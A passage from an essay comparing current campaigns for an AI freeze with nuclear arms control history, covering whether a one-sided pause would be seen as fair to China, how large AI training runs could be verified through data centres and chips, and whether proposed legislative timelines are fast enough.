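A freeze could look unfair to whichever country was behind. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They think the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Since the leading AI companies are American, China would have similar reasons to distrust a freeze. Critics of the nuclear freeze made the same objection when they argued that it would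 preserve Soviet gains.

Forsberg's freeze was popular partly because it asked both superpowers to stop. AI campaigners have adopted the name of the freeze but so far not this demand, which was its most popular feature. Irreplaceable's plan aims at federal legislation, and Resistbot's petition asks Congress for a pause without seeking a matching commitment from China. If the nuclear polls are a guide, support will drop once opponents argue that China would carry on.

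One-sided steps can still be useful opening moves, as when Moscow announced a halt to nuclear testing in 1958 and Kennedy announced one in 1963. In both cases, however, the other government was already interested in an agreement.

### Verification

Governments could agree on SALT without inspectors because satellites could count missile silos. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the largest AI projects could be monitored in a similar way because they need huge data centres and advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three suppliers, while each nuclear-related item on the exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

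Counting data centres would not reveal what the chips inside them were doing, just as satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The paper discusses one possible remedy, in which an auditor sends a problem to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with training that its owner has not reported. All of this depends on advanced AI continuing to need vast amounts of computing power. If programmers learn to train it with much less, or to spread training over many small sites, the comparison with missile silos no longer holds.

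The paper proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which governments would join because of security concerns and a desire for chips. This matches the history of nuclear safeguards, in which protesters played almost no part. But the agency would harmonise and monitor rules that countries had first adopted at home. Public pressure could help persuade legislatures to pass those rules, which would give opponents of AI a more direct route to international inspection than opponents of nuclear power ever had.

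### Speed

Nine years passed between the Bravo explosion and the test ban, and more than seven between Forsberg's "Call to Halt" and the INF Treaty. Irreplaceable proposes a faster timetable of building a coalition in 2027, making AI an issue in the 2028 election, pressing a new president and Congress to act in 2029, and having binding rules in place by 1 January 2030.

That may still be too slow. The 2024 paper on international institutions estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. In that case, the new rules would take effect about when companies finished the models the campaigners most want to prevent. Governments missed a similar chance to ban MIRVs, which would have been easiest before testing was complete.

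Moving faster has its own risks. Politicians took up the nuclear freeze earlier than Forsberg had planned, and the resulting House resolution did not stop any weapons. Sanders and his allies introduced their bill in September 2026, a few weeks after Irreplaceable was founded and before it had started building its coalition.
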